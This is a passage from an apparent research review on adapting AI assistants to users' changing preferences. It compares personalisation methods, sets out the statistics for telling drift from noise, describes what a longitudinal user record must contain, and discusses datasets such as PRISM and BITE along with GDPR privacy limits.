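| SPRInG | Text that the user's adapter predicts poorly | Little beyond a filter for garbled text | Up to 50 saved texts | Real people's writing over time |
| SDPO | A reply that makes the last answer look wrong | Many small updates | No explicit protection | Simulated users with scripted changes |
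| CORE | A clear remark about a lasting preference | Defers or ignores the remark | Separate categories | Generated dialogues |

PAHF and CORE can update from a single statement, which is ideal when the statement is clear and describes a lasting preference. Both rely on a language model to interpret that statement, so a misreading can immediately replace a correct belief about the user. PAHF can attach a condition to a note, as with Kate's tea, but its experiments don't separately measure how often a passing request overwrites a lasting preference. Discounting needs several choices to change its estimate, so a single odd choice has little effect, but it is slower to reflect a real change that the user announces.

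Of the six methods, only SPRInG was tested on changes that real people went through naturally. Its tests measure how closely the output resembles what those people wrote next, not whether they would have liked it. The other experiments show that a method can follow a change that researchers introduced. Simulated users match the individuals they imitate so poorly that the speed of adaptation in these tests is weak evidence of how quickly the same method would adapt to a real person.

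### Changes that the user never states

Suppose a user gradually comes to prefer short answers but never says so. Non-stationary DPO and PEARL can still detect the change if the user keeps comparing or rating answers, because the new preference will show up in the choices or as larger prediction errors. SDPO could also detect it if the user starts replying "so which one should I buy?" after long comparisons, since that message makes the long comparison less likely in hindsight. SPRInG might detect a change in the user's own writing style, but people who write short messages don't necessarily want short answers.

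PAHF would keep sending long answers until the user objected. CORE might infer something from an indirect remark, but it is designed to wait when the meaning is unclear. Ratings and corrections come too late to prevent the first mistake when a life event alters a preference before the user has reacted to any answer, as in HorizonBench.

One possible solution is to combine the methods. After a run of unusually large prediction errors, the assistant could ask whether the user's preferences have changed and use the reply to revise one note or category. PEARL already calculates such an error signal, and PAHF can ask the user and save the reply, but it asks only when its notes aren't enough to resolve the request. The combination would still need some reaction from the user, and it would get none from someone who skims long answers without rating them or complaining.

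## What a record of one user over time must contain

A user history is the dated record of one person's conversations, choices and corrections. It may show that the user picked long answers in March and short ones in June. The cause could be noise, circumstances, a lasting change in preference or the assistant's own influence, and a revision method can tell which only if the history contains evidence that distinguishes them.

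### From questions to contents

To tell drift from noise, a system needs the same choice more than once. If a user sees the same two answers again after a day and switches, the switch is probably noise. After three months, it could be noise or drift. Let p be the chance that the user picks the long answer in spring and q the chance in autumn. The rate at which choices months apart disagree, minus the average rate for choices a day apart, is then

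$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

If p is 80% and q is 50%, choices from different seasons disagree 50% of the time, and choices from the same season disagree 41% of the time on average. Drift accounts for the whole 9-point gap. The record therefore needs quick repeats within each season as well as the slow repeat across seasons. The kidney-allocation study had both kinds, though only over two weeks, while *DRACULA* had only the slow kind.

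A change in a user's situation can look like preference drift, so the record must also include the task and the circumstances. Suppose a user picks long answers 90% of the time at a desk and 30% of the time on a phone. In March, the user makes 80% of requests at the desk and picks long answers 78% of the time overall. In June, the user is travelling and makes only 30% of requests at the desk, so the overall figure falls to 48% even though the user's preferences haven't changed. The device is easy to log, but only the user knows whether an answer is for a colleague or whether there is time to read it.

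To date a change, the record needs a timestamp on every choice and a note of major life events, which suggest when the change may have happened. In the HorizonBench human study, Li and colleagues asked at each follow-up about significant life events other than the planned ones. Participants also predicted their own later ratings and could explain any rating that differed from their prediction by two points or more. Such an explanation might reveal a passing mood that the rating alone would not.

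A record should also identify the user's first conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but the data did not label anyone's first conversation. The researchers had to exclude everyone who was active in the first three months of the data and assume that most of the remaining users were new.

Researchers can detect the assistant's influence only if they know which answers the user saw and the assistant varies some of them at random. Suppose it gives long answers to 10 of 100 requests, chosen at random, and short answers to the other 90. The user approves of 7 long answers and 63 short ones. The log then contains nine times as many approved short answers as approved long ones, although the user approved of 70% of each kind. Researchers can easily correct for this if the record includes the probability of showing each kind.

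Randomly varying single answers reveals what the user likes now, but not whether the assistant caused that preference. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign different assistants to different users. They can't easily test different assistants on the same person, because a month of short answers may change what that person prefers the next month. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) took a simpler approach. It collected 3,080 conversations between people and language models, and asked participants after each session whether their opinions had changed. These reports are useful, but people may miss a gradual change and can't know what they would have thought without the conversation.

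Someone can like an answer on first reading and regret following it a week later, so the record needs judgements from both times. It also needs the full text of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Without it, a user's choice of a short answer over a long one with an obvious mistake could be mistaken for a preference for short answers.

### A sample entry

This is what one entry could look like for an invented user.

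| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 March 2026, 08:10 |
| Request | Which of two phone plans to take |
| Circumstances | For personal use, on a phone, in a hurry (the user's own report) |
| Recent life events | New job since 2 March |
| Answer A | 60 words, recommends the cheaper plan (full text kept) |
| Answer B | 350 words, recommends the same plan but warns about the cost of calls abroad (full text kept) |
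| Reason for this pair | Random test, with a 1 in 10 chance at each request; a coin toss put A on the left |
| Assistant | Model version, and the profile in its prompt: "likes detail" |
| Choice | A |
| Same pair again | 11 March: A; 8 June: B |
| Later judgement | 2 April, after the first bill: "B would have saved me money" |
| Permission | The text stays on the phone; researchers get the choices, dates and answer lengths |

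Choosing A contradicts the profile, but the user was in a hurry, so the choice is weak evidence of a lasting preference for short answers. The complaint in April is about a missing fact. A sixty-word answer that included the warning might have pleased this user more than either answer did.

The entry also shows how tests for drift and delayed judgements can interfere with each other. By June, the user knows from the bill that B was right about the calls, so choosing B is weak evidence of whether their taste in length has changed. Tests for drift should use pairs whose consequences the user has not experienced, and delayed judgements should use different pairs.

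Software can record the time, device and model version automatically. Users have to make an effort to report their circumstances, life events and later judgement, so a system could request these for a small random sample of conversations. If it asked only after complaints, the record would contain mostly failures.

### How many choices it takes

The number of choices needed to detect a change depends on its size. To compare the share of long answers before the change, p₁, with the share after it, p₂, the standard formula for the number of choices in each period is

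$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a user who hasn't changed will trigger a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will catch a real change of this size four times in five. For a fall from 80% to 50%, n is 38.5, or 39 choices before and 39 after. A reversal from 80% to 20% takes only about 10 in each period, but a fall from 80% to 70% takes 294.

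People rarely supply that much. In the PRISM split that Rezk and colleagues used, new users averaged 14.5 comparisons each. With seven before a change and seven after it, the same kind of test would detect a fall from 80% to 50% only about one time in five, even if every pair were a clean test of length. Even months of use might yield few comparisons. The users in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* averaged 68 conversations over up to six months, and the sample deliberately included many very active people. If an assistant asked for a comparison in a tenth of those conversations, it would collect about seven per user.

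The figure of 39 is also optimistic because it assumes that researchers know when the change happened and test only one preference. Testing every possible date would produce more false alarms. Someone who tests 20 stable preferences at the 5% level should expect one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by 20 to correct for this raises the requirement to 74 choices before the change and 74 after, for each preference.

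PEARL shows that an assistant can try something else before it has this much evidence. Researchers who only want to know whether people change at all also need less data from each person. The squared gap (p − q)² is positive whichever way someone changes, so it doesn't cancel out when some people come to like long answers and others short ones. With enough participants, a few repeats from each would show how much people change overall, but not which people changed.

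### Asking again after the decision

A system called BITE collects delayed judgements during ordinary use. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built it as an extension for the Chrome browser that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It follows conversations on nine topics, such as travel, shopping and homework, in four steps:

1. After a conversation on one of these topics, a pop-up asks the user to rate it for qualities such as relevance, clarity and trust.
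2. The extension then checks the emails that the user opens in Gmail. If one has the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE treats it as a sign that the user may have acted on the advice. A booking confirmation after a conversation about travel is the paper's example.
3. BITE shows the old request and answer again, and asks whether they influenced the decision and whether the user would now rate them differently.
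4. It asks for permission to share the browsing history between the two moments. Until the user agrees, the list of sites, times and page titles stays in the browser.

The consent is staged, in that the user decides about each period separately, once it is clear what the data is for.

The matching rule is crude. An email matches a conversation only if more than half of the different words across the two appear in both. An email with 80 different words can't match a conversation with 300, even if the conversation contains all 80, because 80/300 is about 27%. Short confirmations will therefore often fail to trigger a follow-up. BITE also misses anything that happens without an email, as well as the conversations that some participants held on their phones, where the extension doesn't run.

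Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Participants rated 71 of the 182 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change (5-point scale) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
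| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Most of the changes were for the worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. Clarity fell 29 times and never rose, yet its p-value was 0.068, probably because the test used one average per person. The test gives that value when four people change and all move in the same direction. Averaging is the right way to treat repeated ratings from the same people, but it leaves at most eight data points. With five qualities tested, a single p-value of 0.045 is weak evidence.

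The limits of the rating scale may also explain part of the pattern. Someone who first gives an answer five out of five for clarity can only lower that rating later, and someone who first sees no harm in it can only raise the harm rating. Random variation would then make the second ratings look worse. BITE also asked people directly whether they would change their ratings, which may have encouraged them to do so. Asking some participants again at random times, with no related event in between, would show how much ratings worsen anyway.

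The interviews give clearer examples. One participant relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it confidently to colleagues, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another read several papers after discussing a school project, then raised their ratings of the answer's relevance and accuracy. Both had learned more about a particular answer, but their standards for a good answer hadn't changed. A system that treated their new ratings as preference drift would wrongly revise its model of their preferences. The record should therefore include the reason for a changed rating as well as the rating itself.

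Follow-ups also accumulate slowly. Participants averaged about nine each in two weeks, so one person would need almost nine weeks to produce 39, and those would cover many different tasks.

### Which datasets hold what

The table compares five sources of data on individuals. LaMP, the only one not yet described, is the personalised-writing benchmark from which Rezk and colleagues took the abstracts and titles in Pref-LaMP.

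| | PRISM and PRISM-X | LaMP (paper titles) | HorizonBench human study | BITE | PersonaMem-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | Same people, new requests | No | Same 52 ratings, seven times | Same answer, rated twice | No |
| Task and circumstances | Type of conversation | The abstract | Planned experiences only | Topic, optional browsing history | Simulated |
| Dates and life events | Dates only | No life events | Both | Dates and related emails | Real dates, simulated events |
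| Answers seen, some varied at random | All answers, in random positions in PRISM-X | No assistant | No assistant | Answers seen, no random variation | Posts seen or skipped |
| Delayed judgements | No | No | Of preferences, not answers | Yes | No |
| Rejected options | Yes, with scores | Only in Pref-LaMP | No | No | Skipped posts |

PRISM's strongest data are on participants' choices. Kirk and colleagues stored the time at which each conversation ended and the score of every answer, including those participants did not choose. After each conversation, participants rated possible reasons for their choice and wrote an average of about 29 words of feedback. PRISM-X brought many of them back, but with new requests and different models. It could have included a few of the answers that each person had scored in 2023, which would have provided repeated judgements with little extra effort.

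HorizonBench has the best schedule for measuring change, but it didn't cover preferences about an assistant's answers. BITE includes answers and later judgements, but no alternative answers for the user to reject.

PersonaMem-v3 contains less information about real users than it appears to. Its events have real timestamps, but its users are composites, and Jiang and colleagues generated the chats, calendars and sensitive life events with a language model. Nearly 64% of the events are skipped posts. The researchers count skips as evidence only when many similar ones occur close together, because a person may skip a post out of dislike or just be busy.

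These datasets can't fill one another's gaps because they describe different people. None comes from an experiment that randomly varied how an assistant behaved towards someone over months, so none can show whether the assistant's behaviour changed that person's preferences.

### Privacy as a limit on the design

A complete record would reveal a great deal about someone's life. The sample entry alone mentions a new job and a phone contract, and suggests calls abroad. Assistants already store much more sensitive information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users and found psychological information in 52% of them. It also classed 28% as containing personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That figure probably includes only obvious kinds of personal data, since the law defines it as any information about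 an identifiable person.

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics, such as their preferences, interests and behaviour. A personalised reward model does this. The law allows profiling, but the developer needs a legal basis, such as consent, and a stated purpose. The developer may collect only the data that this purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but choosing a shorter answer would rarely have such effects.

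These rules are in tension with research on drift, which benefits from keeping detailed data for years in case it turns out to matter. People can also ask for their data to be erased in many situations. Deleting an entry from a log doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. If a method stores only a few weights per user, the system can refit them without the entry, but correcting the parts of the model that all users share is much harder.

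Much of the record can stay on the user's device. With a method like LoRe, a server could send several candidate answers with their component scores, and the device could apply the user's private weights and display the highest-scoring answer. The server would still see the request, but not the weights or the choices used to fit them. Developers would need choices from other people, possibly volunteers, to train the shared components.

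Even a system with local storage may send some data elsewhere. BITE keeps browsing histories in the browser, but it sorts conversations by topic with a 70-billion-parameter language model. Few personal computers can run a model that large, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe it as part of the system's backend, so some text probably left participants' machines.

Another option is to remove sensitive details before a request leaves the device. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* trained language models to rewrite requests this way, and over 94% of the rewritten requests no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. The rewritten requests kept roughly the same meaning. But rewriting can also remove the circumstances that a record needs, since "my father's diagnosis" and "a diagnosis" may call for answers in very different tones.

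Users also limit what a record can hold. Kirk and colleagues had PRISM-X participants rate six ways of personalising an assistant for usefulness, comfort and control. Participants preferred methods that ask over methods that infer (74.2 against 52.5 out of 100). The table shows the combined scores.

| What the assistant learns from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76 |
| Ratings of answers | 73 |
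| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Physical reactions, through a camera | 36 |

Chat history scored 71 for usefulness but 58 for control. These participants had already volunteered for two studies that recorded their ratings, so the general public may be less willing to share data. For the sample entry, the results suggest that it is better to ask the user whether they are in a hurry than to guess from how they type, and better to let them report a new job than to find it in their email.

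Most of BITE's participants were comfortable with its consent requests, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. This control makes measurement harder because people are most likely to withhold data from an illness or a break-up, when their preferences may also be changing most. The record should mark that something is missing, without revealing what, so that researchers don't assume nothing happened during that time.
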